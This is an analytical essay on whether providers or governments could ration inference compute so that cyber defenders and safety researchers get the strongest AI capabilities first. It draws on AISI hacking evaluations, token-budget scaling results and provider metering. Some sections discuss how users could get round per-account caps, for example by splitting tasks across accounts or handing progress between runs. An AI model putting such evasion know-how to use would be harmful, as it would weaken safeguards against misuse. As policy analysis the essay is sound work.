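# Rationing Inference Compute to Decide Who Gets the Strongest AI Capabilities

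## Inference compute, and what it would mean to ration it

Inference compute, also called test-time compute, is the computation used to run a trained AI model rather than to train it. A model often does better on a hard task when it can use more inference compute, and the best results can be expensive. Whoever controls the computers could ration inference compute by giving more to people who defend computer systems or study AI safety, and less to everyone else, so that the strongest capabilities reach the favoured group first. Most of the evidence on whether this could work comes from cybersecurity, where researchers have measured how performance changes with the amount of compute used, and from the fast fall in the cost of running models.

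### Training once, running many times

A developer first trains a model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. This takes training compute, which the developer pays for once. After that, every question to the model takes inference compute, which somebody has to pay for each time. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, compared training to sending an employee through school and university, and inference to the time the employee then gets to do the job.

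Usage is counted in tokens, fragments of text about three-quarters of an English word long. OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens* distinguishes the tokens a user sends from the tokens the model produces. The tokens produced include "reasoning tokens", the working a model writes before its visible answer. OpenAI bills users for this working even though they don't see it, so a two-line reply can cost as much as a long essay.

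Models that write out such working are called reasoning models. An agent goes further by working through many steps by itself, running programs, reading the results and correcting its mistakes. Both can use vastly different amounts of compute on different jobs. *More compute, more capability*, a briefing from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a skilled person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work. These figures come only from software engineering and hacking exercises, and individual tasks vary widely around the trend.

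*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, separates two effects that such figures combine. A larger task needs more tokens, just as it would take a human more hours. Spending more tokens on the same task can also produce a better or more reliable answer. Redwood reserves the term "inference scaling" for this second case, where the cost rises as a fraction of what a human would charge. A cap on tokens makes some answers worse and puts some long tasks out of reach altogether.

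Users can already choose how much compute the same model uses. *Effort*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, describes five settings from "low" to "max" and recommends the second highest for long-running work with token budgets in the millions. The setting only influences how many tokens the model uses, and even at low effort the model still reasons at length about a hard enough problem. A token budget is stricter because the software stops the model once it has used a set number of tokens on a task.

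Measuring a model at many budgets instead of one gives its capability curve. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, build the curve by running a model several times on each task and noting how many tokens each run had used when it first succeeded. For tasks with a plain pass or fail, the score at budget t is

S(t) = (runs that had succeeded by t tokens) / (all runs).

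Suppose that two out of five runs succeed, one after 1 million tokens and one after 8 million. The same model then scores 20 per cent on the task at a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 40 per cent at 50 million. McFadyen and colleagues point out that both ends of this curve matter, because scores at large budgets indicate what well-funded actors could do, and scores at small budgets indicate what a misuser with little money could do. A ration would put different users at different points on the curve.

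### One long run or many separate attempts

Serial use of a 50-million-token budget puts all of it into one long run, in which the agent explores, fails, and builds on what it has learned. Parallel use splits the budget across separate attempts, for example twenty of 2.5 million tokens each.

Long serial runs need some engineering, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests, the smallest limit was 200,000 tokens. Whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the earlier steps with a summary the model had written, and the run continued.

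Parallel use is simpler, but it requires a way to choose among the answers. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares how many tokens different selection methods use. Taking the majority answer, or keeping whichever program passes the example tests that come with the problem, uses no further tokens. Asking the model to judge its own candidates can use as many tokens as generating another full answer, and may do worse. Given the same batches of candidate programs, selecting by example tests produced 453 correct submissions out of 500, while the model judge produced 376, partly because it often returned no usable choice. Some tasks also can't be attempted more than once, because an agent that has already sent an email or changed a database can't discard that attempt and try again.

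The gain from running attempts in parallel is also limited. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 10 per cent, twenty attempts raise the chance to 88 per cent, but when p is 0.1 per cent, they raise it to only 2 per cent. This explains the observation in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) that parallel methods level off once the easier problems are gone, and that further progress needs more compute for each answer.

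The difference matters for rationing because twenty people with small budgets can make twenty separate attempts and pool the results. They would find it harder to piece together one long run, since each would have to hand over the state of the work to the next.

### Ord's argument about unequal access

The idea that run-time spending divides users comes largely from Ord, who argued for it in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, February 2025) and revised the argument in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (October 2025).

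While developers improved models mainly by training bigger ones, they bore the cost and every customer benefited. Anyone could use the best system in the world for about $20 a month. Ord compares this to Andy Warhol's remark that the president and the man on the street corner drink the same Coke, and no amount of money buys a better one. When the improvement comes from inference, the cost recurs with each use and the provider has to pass it on. The cost can also vary by task, so a user can spend a thousand times more on a hard mathematics problem than on a simple question, whereas a larger training run makes every task more expensive. People with more money can therefore buy better answers, and Ord concludes that the time when everyone got much the same AI is over. His first evidence was OpenAI's decision to charge ten times as much for access to the version that used the most inference compute.

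How much can money buy in this way? The February essay offers a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude, that is, factors of ten:

effective scale = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference.

By this rule, using 10,000 times more inference compute improves performance about as much as a training run 600 times larger. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates nearly the same tradeoff, but adds that models trained with more compute score higher at any inference budget and that extra inference stops helping past a certain point. The top performance therefore requires both a strong model and a large inference budget.

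Ord's argument has a second half, about quantity. If each task takes a hundred times more compute, the same chips can serve only a hundredth as many tasks, and someone has to decide which. In the 80,000 Hours interview Ord's greatest worry was not rich customers. It was that a company might keep the largest budgets for its own important work, or that its government might want them, while nobody outside knew what the model could do at that level. (He was speaking, he said, of the next couple of years and not of any long-run state of affairs.)

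Redwood Research's distinction weakens the argument somewhat. When token use rises only because the job is larger, a rich user is buying more work at the going rate, as rich users always could, rather than better advice. Performance at low settings has also improved, and Anthropic tells developers that low settings on its Claude Fable 5 model often beat the second-highest setting on earlier models. A ration would act on the gap in capability that remains between users at any given moment.

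Ord treats the gap as a problem, but others saw a use in it. In *The Politics of Inference Scaling*, written soon after OpenAI announced its o3 reasoning model, Leicht makes the same Warhol comparison but adds that expensive inference should hinder misuse for a while, because a criminal would have to spend heavily at one of the few services able to run the best models, and those services can watch for abuse. Leicht expects falling costs to end this protection, and warns that governments might keep the surveillance powers they acquire in the meantime. Rationing extends the idea, since a deliberate rule might sort users better than price already does.

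### What counts as a compute ration

AI companies already divide scarce chips among competing uses. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its compute among serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and its statement that demand has historically exceeded capacity. Under those conditions, giving more compute to anyone leaves less for others.

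A compute ration is a limit or a guarantee, set by rule, on how much inference compute a user gets. It differs from three neighbouring arrangements:

- A model restriction governs who may use a given model, or get certain kinds of answer from it, at any budget.
- A delayed release governs when people get the model. The two often go together: Leicht, in a later post, describes how Anthropic's Mythos model went first to defenders, who could use the early access to repair weaknesses.
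- A high price limits use too, but it sorts people by what they will pay, and anyone with the money can have as much as they like.

A useful check for rationing is whether two users offered the same model at the same price would still get different amounts of compute because of who they are or what they are doing.

In its simplest form, a compute ration would let a verified security team spend 50 million tokens on a task while limiting other users of the same model to 2.5 million. These figures are realistic, since AISI has tested models at both budgets and found a large difference in the length of cyber task they could complete. At the prices Yang and colleagues list for Claude Opus 5.5, $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written, 50 million tokens cost between $200 and $1,000 before discounts, and 2.5 million cost between $10 and $50. An attacker with ordinary means could afford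 the larger budget, so limiting access would depend on the rule rather than the price.

Allowing only approved users to open a model is a model restriction. Access depends on approval, regardless of the user's budget. If the provider also gave some approved users larger budgets than others, it would be rationing compute as well as restricting the model.

A premium subscription allocates inference compute by price: anyone who pays can have it, including criminals. It becomes rationing if the provider gives the premium allowance to vetted defenders for free or refuses to sell it to people who fail a check.

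The queue in which hospitals go first is the hard case, because whether it rations compute depends on how much capacity is free, and that can change within a day. When chips are short and the queue never clears, the hospitals' guarantee comes out of other people's share, so the queue is a ration. When there is capacity to spare, everyone gets the same amount and some get it a few minutes later, which is closer to a delay.

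Rations can also apply to whole groups. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the US government could require AI companies to devote a set percentage of their compute to outside customers and another to safety research. This would guarantee each group a minimum without determining how much any one customer or researcher gets. It could also limit the compute left for other uses. If the customers' minimum were 100 per cent, research on more capable models would have to stop.

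### The argument in five premises

The case for rationing is that it would give the strongest capabilities first to people who would use them well, and keep those people ahead long enough to do some good. This argument rests on five premises.

1. Top performance needs much inference compute. If a small budget gets nearly the same results, the favoured users gain little and the others lose little. Control over who may use the model would then matter far more than control over how much they use it.

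2. Providers can meter use, and the limits hold. If people can get round a cap by opening more accounts, buying from resellers or running a comparable model on their own machines, it binds mainly those who obey it. A determined attacker is unlikely to be among them.

3. Somebody can choose the right recipients. If the check lets attackers through, the ration arms them. If it turns away the volunteer who maintains a widely used piece of software, or a small hospital with no security staff, it leaves weak points undefended while better-connected organisations get more than they need.

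4. Extra compute helps the recipients enough. They may lack the staff to act on what the model finds, or the work may not improve with more tokens. Everyone else has then given up compute for nothing. Where the purpose is defence, "enough" has a further meaning: the defenders must gain more than attackers would have gained from the same freedom.

5. The advantage lasts long enough. The head start is the time between favoured users having a capability and everyone else being able to afford or obtain it. If that is shorter than the time it takes to repair the software or finish the research, rationing changes who sees the danger first but not what happens.

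A scheme to hold back attackers must meet all five conditions at once. A guarantee of compute for safety researchers depends less on the second, because they can benefit from a reserved share even if others exceed their own limits, as long as the researchers actually get the reserved chips. It depends more on the fourth, because the compute is taken from another use, and the researchers' results have to be worth what that use would have produced.

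## Does the strongest performance depend on how much compute a run gets?

Rationing can only withhold the capability that extra tokens would have added. The first premise therefore depends on how much capability rises between the token budget ordinary users would get and the one favoured users would get.

### Why the curve has a logarithmic axis

Researchers usually draw the curve with tokens on a logarithmic axis, so that each equal step to the right multiplies the budget by ten instead of adding a fixed amount. They do this partly to save room, since budgets run from thousands of tokens to hundreds of millions. The other reason is that the curve often comes out nearly straight. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study from March 2026 with the security company Irregular, every doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success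 rate. In symbols,

success rate ≈ a + b × log₁₀(tokens),

where b is the gain from ten times as many tokens. AISI offers the illustration of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent of the time with 50 million, which makes b about 18 points. On that line, going from 2 million tokens to 4 million adds about 5 points. Going from 25 million to 50 million adds the same 5 points and uses more than twelve times as many extra tokens.

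The gains follow a logarithm partly because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI found that this holds even when comparing only the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task. If a test contains about as many hour-long tasks as ten-hour tasks, each tenfold increase in the token budget brings a similar number of additional tasks within reach. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) derives the same logarithmic relationship by treating reasoning as a random search through a network of skills that the model learned in training.

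### What AISI measured

The study with Irregular gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt on AISI's hacking exercises and up to 1,000 steps on Irregular's. Models from November 2025 benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators normally allowed, while older models gained less. Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. AISI's full suite has 71 such tasks, so 8 per cent of it would be about six.

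McFadyen and colleagues then extended the work beyond hacking. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five public tests, with five runs per task under each of two conditions. The software reported whether each answer was right in one condition and only acknowledged the answer in the other. A model could submit up to 999 answers in a run, but the software stopped the run early if the model kept giving the same one. For hacking, they reused AISI's data from ten models on the 71 exercises and from five models on a simulated attack on a company network.

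The table shows the average gain when McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget from the top of other evaluators' typical range to their own, higher limit.

| Test | What it contains | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions across many subjects | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Research-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
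| TerminalBench | Technical work at a command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Repairs to real software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath result rests on only twelve problems, and the gain varied by about 11 points either way across models. AISI also reports that software performance rose by about 25 per cent between 1 million and 10 million tokens. This is consistent with the small software gains, because most of the improvement came within the range that evaluators already use and little came after it. A ration would therefore hurt programmers if it held them to 1 million tokens but would hardly matter at 16 million.

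On the hacking exercises, by contrast, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. The standard for this was modest, since McFadyen and colleagues counted a model as still improving if ten times more tokens would add at least one point.

McFadyen and colleagues' curves vary only the budget, which many comparisons fail to do. They follow the method that *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of AI agents in computer security, recommends: taking one completed run and working out what it would have achieved under a lower limit. For rationing, though, the low-budget end of the curves may understate what a capped user could get. Nothing pushes a model in the middle of a 50-million-token run to save tokens, whereas a user with 2.5 million tokens can tell the model to be brief and to try the most likely approach first.

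### Twenty times the tokens, seven times the horizon

AISI also expresses the effect as a time horizon, here the length of hacking task, in expert working time, at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. At the frontier, AISI estimates a horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Twenty times the tokens bought seven times the horizon. If the relation is a power law, its exponent is

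log 7 / log 20 ≈ 0.65,

so doubling the budget lengthens the horizon by a factor of 2^0.65, or about 1.6. One recent model went from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours over the same range, a sixfold rise and nearly the same exponent.

The return is less than proportional but still large, since a two-hour task fits in an afternoon and a 14-hour task takes most of two working days. The 14-hour figure is uncertain, though. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the longest task in AISI's suite took 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more, so unless AISI has since added longer ones, a 14-hour horizon is longer than any task it timed. The post also explains that AISI normally keeps the limit at 2.5 million tokens because, without it, the best models succeed too often for a horizon to be calculated.

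### Why newer models gain more

Extra tokens help a model only if it can work reliably for long enough to use them. Suppose an attack needs thirty steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time finishes in 4 per cent of runs, while one that does so 99 per cent of the time finishes in 74 per cent. A bigger token budget mostly lets the weaker model keep going after a mistake has already ruined the attack. AISI and Irregular describe similar problems in older models, which lost track of their work, failed to recover from errors and planned badly over long stretches.

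McFadyen and colleagues separated the improvement between generations into three parts. Newer models solved a wider range of tasks on all six tests that entered this analysis, and on five of the six they solved them more consistently. Savings in tokens were patchier, with clear reductions on four tests. As a result, the choice of budget changes how fast AI seems to be moving. Over the past year's models, AISI finds that the trend in hacking horizons is about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. (The averages hide some backsliding. On 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the suite, newer models did worse than their predecessors.)

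Each new model widens the gap in performance between a small compute budget and a large one, which gives the group with the larger budget a greater advantage. But newer models also start succeeding at lower budgets, so a fixed cap in tokens allows more work with every release. McFadyen and colleagues' estimates imply that, on the hacking exercises every model could solve, the newest model needed only about 40 per cent as many output tokens as the oldest, released a year earlier.

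### Why the health test levelled off

HealthBench gives a model a medical conversation and scores the reply against a list of points written by physicians. All six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. An agent advising a patient can't test its answer the way an agent attacking a computer can run its exploit and see whether it works. It can reread and reword its answer, but this gives it no new information, and in nearly every HealthBench run the models ended up repeating themselves.

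Lack of feedback may not be the whole explanation. McFadyen and colleagues also consider that the models may lack the medical knowledge, that the AI grader may not recognise better answers, or that their software may have been a poor fit for the test. Results on Humanity's Last Exam still support the point about feedback, since repeated answers added 25 points with feedback from the software on whether the model was right, and 9 points without it.

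Feedback can also come from looking things up. *Proof of Time* (2026), a test of how well models judge scientific ideas, allowed agents 15, 30 or 50 messages to search a fixed body of evidence. Most models improved a good deal with more messages. Anthropic's improved most steeply, while OpenAI's levelled off sooner. Extra compute therefore helps when more work can turn up something that corrects the answer, which does not depend neatly on whether the subject is technical.

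### Plateaus across many models

Fernando Ruiloba Portilla, a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was less optimistic about the benefits of inference compute in August 2026. He collected many models' scores on public benchmarks, grouped them by the number of tokens used, and averaged the ten best scores in each group. The averages rose with token use and then levelled off in every half-year he examined. Later models scored higher with the same number of tokens, and performance on most benchmarks peaked at larger token budgets over time. But in most periods, the model that used the most tokens did not have the highest score.

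AISI's experiment varies one model's token budget, while Portilla's method compares different models that happened to use different numbers of tokens. The models that used the most may have done so because they were struggling, so a plateau across models is compatible with every model improving when it gets more tokens. His benchmarks also consist mostly of questions, with few of the long tasks using tools on which AISI saw the most persistent gains. His data do show, however, that a high token count does not indicate a good answer, and that no period has yet produced unlimited gains.

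Portilla made one comparison within a model family, between OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which are open-weight models (anyone can download them). The larger model, trained with nine times as much compute, scored higher at every budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained five times as much per extra token. On another benchmark the smaller model gained more, perhaps because the tasks were easy enough for it. When tasks are hard, extra inference compute tends to help the stronger model more.

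### Trading training for inference

How far can a user with a weaker model catch up by running it for longer? Portilla finds that on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens to match a score that the others reached with 111,300. He gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but his own counts yield a smaller one:

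log₁₀(1,600,000 / 111,300) = log₁₀(14.4) ≈ 1.2.

A difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude would mean 25 times as many tokens, but the true ratio is about 14. Both figures are rough because he sorted the models into training bands that were each a factor of ten wide.

The corrected number still agrees with earlier work. Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson estimated in 2023 that a developer could use about one order of magnitude less compute for training by using one or two orders of magnitude more for inference. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes this as a rule of thumb for each technique, with amounts that varied a good deal between techniques and subjects. Portilla's corrected ratio equates ten times the inference compute with about 0.86 orders of magnitude of training compute. This is a little above the 0.7 in the rule of thumb from Ord's Forethought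 essay and within the range of 0.5 to 1 that Ord drew partly from Villalobos and Atkinson.

Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* estimates that training and inference compute can substitute for each other over a few orders of magnitude at most, beyond which more of one replaces very little of the other. Someone denied large inference budgets on the best model could therefore match some of its results by running a model one step behind for about fourteen times as long. They could not match the best model's results at its own largest budgets, so rationing could reserve at most those results.

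In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord also tried to measure how much of AI's recent progress came from inference. He compared Anthropic's reasoning model Sonnet 3.7 with the older Sonnet model he assumes it was built on. He drew a line through the reasoning model's scores at different token counts and measured how far the older model fell below it. That gap is the gain from the extra training at equal token counts. The rest of the improvement came from using up to 30 times as many tokens.

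On a set of hard mathematics problems, training accounted for 6 points and inference for 28, or 82 per cent of the total gain. Inference's share was 63 per cent on GPQA Diamond and 92 per cent on a mock mathematics competition. If those figures are typical, a cap that forced reasoning models to answer briefly would remove most of their advantage on such questions.

Ord's figures may not be typical, because they come from one pair of models, both now old. The division is also somewhat artificial, since the older model could not have made good use of the longer reasoning that its successor learned in training. Two Epoch AI researchers credited training with about half, using the same data. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to Ord's wider argument, objects that the evidence on this kind of training is thin and that developers have probably become much more efficient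 at it since. The underlying models have also improved, and that progress reaches every user, whatever their budget. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, shows that Anthropic's pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any training in reasoning, has fallen over time, as OpenAI's has.

### What repeated attempts can buy

A user can also spend a large budget on many separate attempts. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, ten independent attempts have about a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of at least one success.

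That result depends heavily on the attempts being independent. A 10 per cent success rate across a test might mean that the model has a 10 per cent chance on every task, or that it always solves one task in ten and never solves the others, in which case ten attempts still solve 10 per cent. Real tests fall in between. If the model had a 20 per cent chance on half the tasks and none on the rest, ten attempts would solve about 45 per cent. Copies of one model share the same knowledge and blind spots, and often fail in the same way.

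McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten short ones that used the same total number of tokens. Splitting the budget this way raised the share of SWE-Bench Pro tasks solved from 67 per cent to only 70. If each short run had had an independent 30 per cent chance of solving each task, ten runs would have solved 97 per cent. The models could not do the remaining tasks in runs of that length, however often they tried. On FrontierMath, splitting the budget made results worse for several of the newest models.

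Splitting helped far more on Humanity's Last Exam, where the score rose from 42 per cent to 61, and on HealthBench, where it rose from 50 to 78. In both results, a task counts as solved if any of the ten runs produced a good answer. A patient given ten pieces of advice, one of them good, would have no grader to identify it. The HealthBench gain may also be partly luck, because the AI grader's scores were noisy and taking the best of ten favours answers the grader happened to overrate. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the noise cancels out on average, but that does not correct the bias from picking the highest score.

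Repeated attempts need a reliable checker to produce a usable result. In the example with a 10 per cent success rate, picking one of the ten answers at random is right 10 per cent of the time, no better than a single try. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 5 per cent of wrong ones. Ten attempts produce on average one correct answer and nine wrong ones, and the checker accepts the correct answer and 0.45 of the wrong ones. Nearly a third of the accepted answers are therefore wrong. Hacking, programming and formal mathematics suit repeated attempts because their checks, such as running a program, are easy to do and hard to pass with a wrong answer.

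Even with a good checker, a user has to decide when to abandon a run. AISI and Irregular recommend tracking the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high for very short runs, because they almost never work. It falls as the budget per run grows, then rises again as more of the budget is spent on runs that have already gone wrong. A ration set above the budget with the lowest cost per success would let a patient user start again with little loss.

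### The most expensive runs

The largest published example used far more compute than AISI's budgets allowed. In September 2026 OpenAI resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a group of about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, and that OpenAI spent about 130 billion output tokens on the problem. Putting the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, took another 17 hours. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the millions of dollars. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) priced the 300 billion tokens that OpenAI used across all the problems it tried at $15 million, which makes the Navier–Stokes share about $6.5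 million.

No private user without great wealth could have paid for that run, so the first premise looks strongest here. But nobody has published an attempt by the same system at a hundredth of the cost, so the run doesn't show how performance changes with compute. Other factors may also have helped, since the model was stronger than any OpenAI had released and staff passed useful findings between groups of agents. Other hard problems have been much cheaper. Willison noted in August that OpenAI reported spending under $2,000 on each of ten mathematical problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade, but had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

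### What a cap could withhold

The strongest performance appears to depend on compute most clearly in long operations whose later steps depend on earlier ones. AISI's The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company, has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. In AISI's tests, no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. With up to 100 million, a later version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. A cap of 2.5 million tokens would have stopped both models, provided that users could not carry work over from one budget to the next. Performance on hard research problems whose solutions can be checked reliably probably depends on compute too, though the evidence is mostly single cases.

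The same cap would have barely limited those models on self-contained hacking exercises. With 2.5 million tokens per task, Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest exercises every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time. These results seem inconsistent with a frontier horizon of two hours at that budget, probably because AISI estimated the two hours from a trend fitted through successive models, and these two were well above that trend. By then, a model could find and exploit a single weakness on a small token budget, even one that would take an expert a full working day.

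Medical advice needs even less compute, and for ordinary software repair, extra compute stops helping at budgets that evaluators already treat as normal. In all these areas, limiting inference compute does little to limit capability, so a provider that wanted to withhold a capability would have to restrict the model itself. Where a cap does limit capability, the provider would have to set it separately for each model and keep lowering it, because a budget too small for this year's model to carry out a network attack may be enough for next year's.

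## Ways to limit or reserve inference compute, and whether the limits hold

A cap on tokens could stop a long network attack only if the attacker couldn't get more tokens some other way. AI and cloud companies and governments have five main ways to control who gets how much inference compute, and each burdens different people.

| Means | Who operates it | Whom it holds back | What it costs ordinary users |
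|---|---|---|---|
| One price for everyone | The AI company | Anyone who can't or won't pay | Money |
| Caps per account or per task | The AI company, or a cloud company that sells its models | Heavy users with only one account | Long jobs stop partway |
| High effort settings for approved users only | The AI company | Everyone without approval | Worse answers to hard questions |
| Reserved capacity, or priority in a queue | The AI company or a cloud company | Nobody while chips are idle; everyone outside the favoured group when chips are short | Delays and refused requests at busy times |
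| Rules for cloud companies and chips | Governments, through cloud companies and chip makers | Customers who fail an identity check, and buyers of controlled chips | Identity checks, and probably higher prices |

### Why one price for everyone sorts users badly

AI companies already limit use by charging for it. At the prices for Claude Opus 5.5, a task of 50 million tokens costs between $200 and $1,000, whether the buyer wants to repair a network or break into it. Charging therefore filters people by how much they expect the result to be worth.

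Suppose a criminal expects to make $100,000 on average from an attack that needs 50 million tokens. To make the attack unprofitable, the provider would have to charge $2,000 per million tokens, a hundred times the price of Opus 5.5's output tokens. A 10,000-token answer would then cost $20 instead of 20 cents, and a difficult software repair that used 16 million tokens would cost $32,000 instead of at most $320. As the price rose, nearly all ordinary users would stop paying well before the criminal did. A government hacking team might keep paying even at that price, because it doesn't need to make a profit.

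Many defenders would give up early too. A criminal keeps the proceeds of an attack, but a volunteer who fixes a flaw in widely used software gets almost none of the benefit, which goes to everyone who runs it. The volunteer can't pay much even when the repair is worth millions to the public. Raising the price for everyone would therefore tend to exclude some of the people a ration is supposed to favour.

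A provider could charge a higher rate only for heavy use, for example after an account passes 2.5 million tokens. People with short questions would still pay the low rate. But security teams are heavy users too, so they would pay more, and anyone could return to the low rate by opening a second account. The provider could give security teams a discount, but it would then have to verify who they were, and access would depend on that verification rather than on price.

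### What a provider can count

Providers can meter tokens precisely. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, and the cloud services that Google and Amazon use to sell AI models. All four count the tokens in every request, and they count a model's hidden reasoning separately from its visible answer.

Most of the limits they publish, however, restrict speed rather than quantity. Anthropic lets entry-tier customers send 30,000 tokens a minute and top-tier customers up to 10 million. An agent could read 50 million tokens in about 28 hours at the entry rate and in five minutes at the top rate. To hold an account to 2.5 million tokens a day by speed alone, a provider would have to allow only about 1,700 tokens a minute, and a user would then wait several minutes for the model to read one long document.

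Customers get higher limits mainly by spending money. OpenAI has six tiers, and customers move up as their total payments pass thresholds ranging from $5 to $1,000. The tiers protect OpenAI from unpaid bills and sudden surges in demand. OpenAI can't tell from a customer's tier what the customer is doing, and an attacker can reach the top tier by paying $1,000.

The evidence about capability supports a cap on each task more than a cap on speed, but the provider sees a stream of requests and has to guess which ones belong to the same task. In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi proposes that providers declare the largest reasoning budget a user can set for a single model call, and back the declaration with signed specifications and logs that an auditor can check. Outsiders could then confirm that a limit exists, but it would not cap a whole task, because one agent's task can involve hundreds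 of calls, as Caparelli Piochi also notes. With a ceiling of 100,000 tokens per call, 500 calls could use up to 50 million tokens.

Daily or weekly caps on an account's token use are hard to set. A weekly cap of 2.5 million tokens would shut out many programmers, since evaluators allow 16 million for a single software repair. A weekly cap of 50 million would let a programmer make three such repairs, but it would also let an attacker use the whole allowance on one long operation.

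Restricting effort settings, which both Anthropic's models and Google's Gemini 3 models have, would be simpler. A provider could check each request for the highest setting against a list of approved accounts. Other users could still finish long jobs but would lose some accuracy on hard questions in subjects such as mathematics. However, an effort setting doesn't cap the total tokens an agent uses. An agent at medium effort can keep working for thousands of steps, and the long attacks for which large token budgets matter most depend on many steps.

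### Whether compute is scarce enough to reserve

Guaranteed capacity helps its holders only when demand exceeds capacity. For example, a provider might be able to serve 100 requests a minute when defenders send 10 and everyone else sends 110. If it turns away the same proportion of each group's requests, it serves about 8 from defenders and 92 from the others. If it guarantees the defenders' requests, it serves all 10 of theirs and 90 of the others'. The guarantee gives defenders a fifth more compute and reduces everyone else's by less than 2 per cent. If the others send only 70 requests, the provider can serve everyone with or without the guarantee.

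Everyone else loses little only if the favoured group is small and the provider lends out reserved chips when that group isn't using them. If the provider instead kept capacity for 10 requests free and defenders sent only 4, it would turn away 6 other requests for no benefit.

Providers already sell guarantees of this kind. Amazon and Google offer a fixed amount of capacity for a fixed fee, Anthropic sells priority commitments, and OpenAI offers a priority service. These go to whoever pays, but a provider could use the same systems to give defenders priority for free.

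Evidence from 2026 on how often the main developers run short of compute is mostly indirect. The most direct is Anthropic's statement, quoted by Gan, that demand has historically exceeded its capacity. The company also changed the weekly limits on Claude Code, its programming agent. In an August announcement quoted by Reece (2026), a software developer, Anthropic said it would permanently raise the standard limit by 25 per cent from 14 September, but a temporary increase of 50 per cent would end at the same time. An allowance that had gone from 100 to 150 would therefore fall to 125, a cut of 17 per cent. Saini (2026), in *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans*, reported the change as an increase, while Reece called it bad news.

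The cut is weak evidence of a shortage. Anthropic didn't explain it, and a company that charges a flat monthly fee has reason to cap use even when chips are idle, because extra tokens cost it money and earn nothing. The temporary increase may even mean Anthropic had spare capacity over the summer. The market for priority is better evidence, since few customers would pay to go first if nobody ever had to wait. Shortages probably occur at busy hours or after a popular release.

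A guarantee would then matter to a hospital during an attack, but hardly at all to a researcher who can leave a job running overnight. Reserving a share of a developer's total compute, by contrast, always displaces other work, even when no customer is waiting, because the developer could use those chips for training or experiments.

Guarantees are also easier to enforce than caps, because the provider only has to check that a few thousand recipients belong to the favoured group. To enforce a cap, it has to check that none of its hundreds of millions of users is posing as several people. But a guarantee doesn't stop attackers and at most makes them wait.

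### A cap of 2.5 million tokens and a task that needs 50 million

Suppose a provider limits each account to 2.5 million tokens, and a user has a task that needs 50 million. Twenty accounts would provide enough tokens, but the user can complete the task this way only if the work can be split well enough among them.

Searching a large program for flaws is easy to split across accounts, because each one can examine a different part. Breaking into a company's network is hard to split this way, because each step depends on earlier ones and every new account must rediscover any information that wasn't passed on to it.

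If one run couldn't hand its progress to the next, the cap would work, because each run of 2.5 million tokens would fall far short of the 30 million that models needed for AISI's simulated attack on a company. But long runs already go through something like a handover whenever the software replaces the earlier steps with a summary, and they continue afterward. By adding more interruptions, a cap would probably make long attacks slower and less reliable, but a provider couldn't count on it to prevent them.

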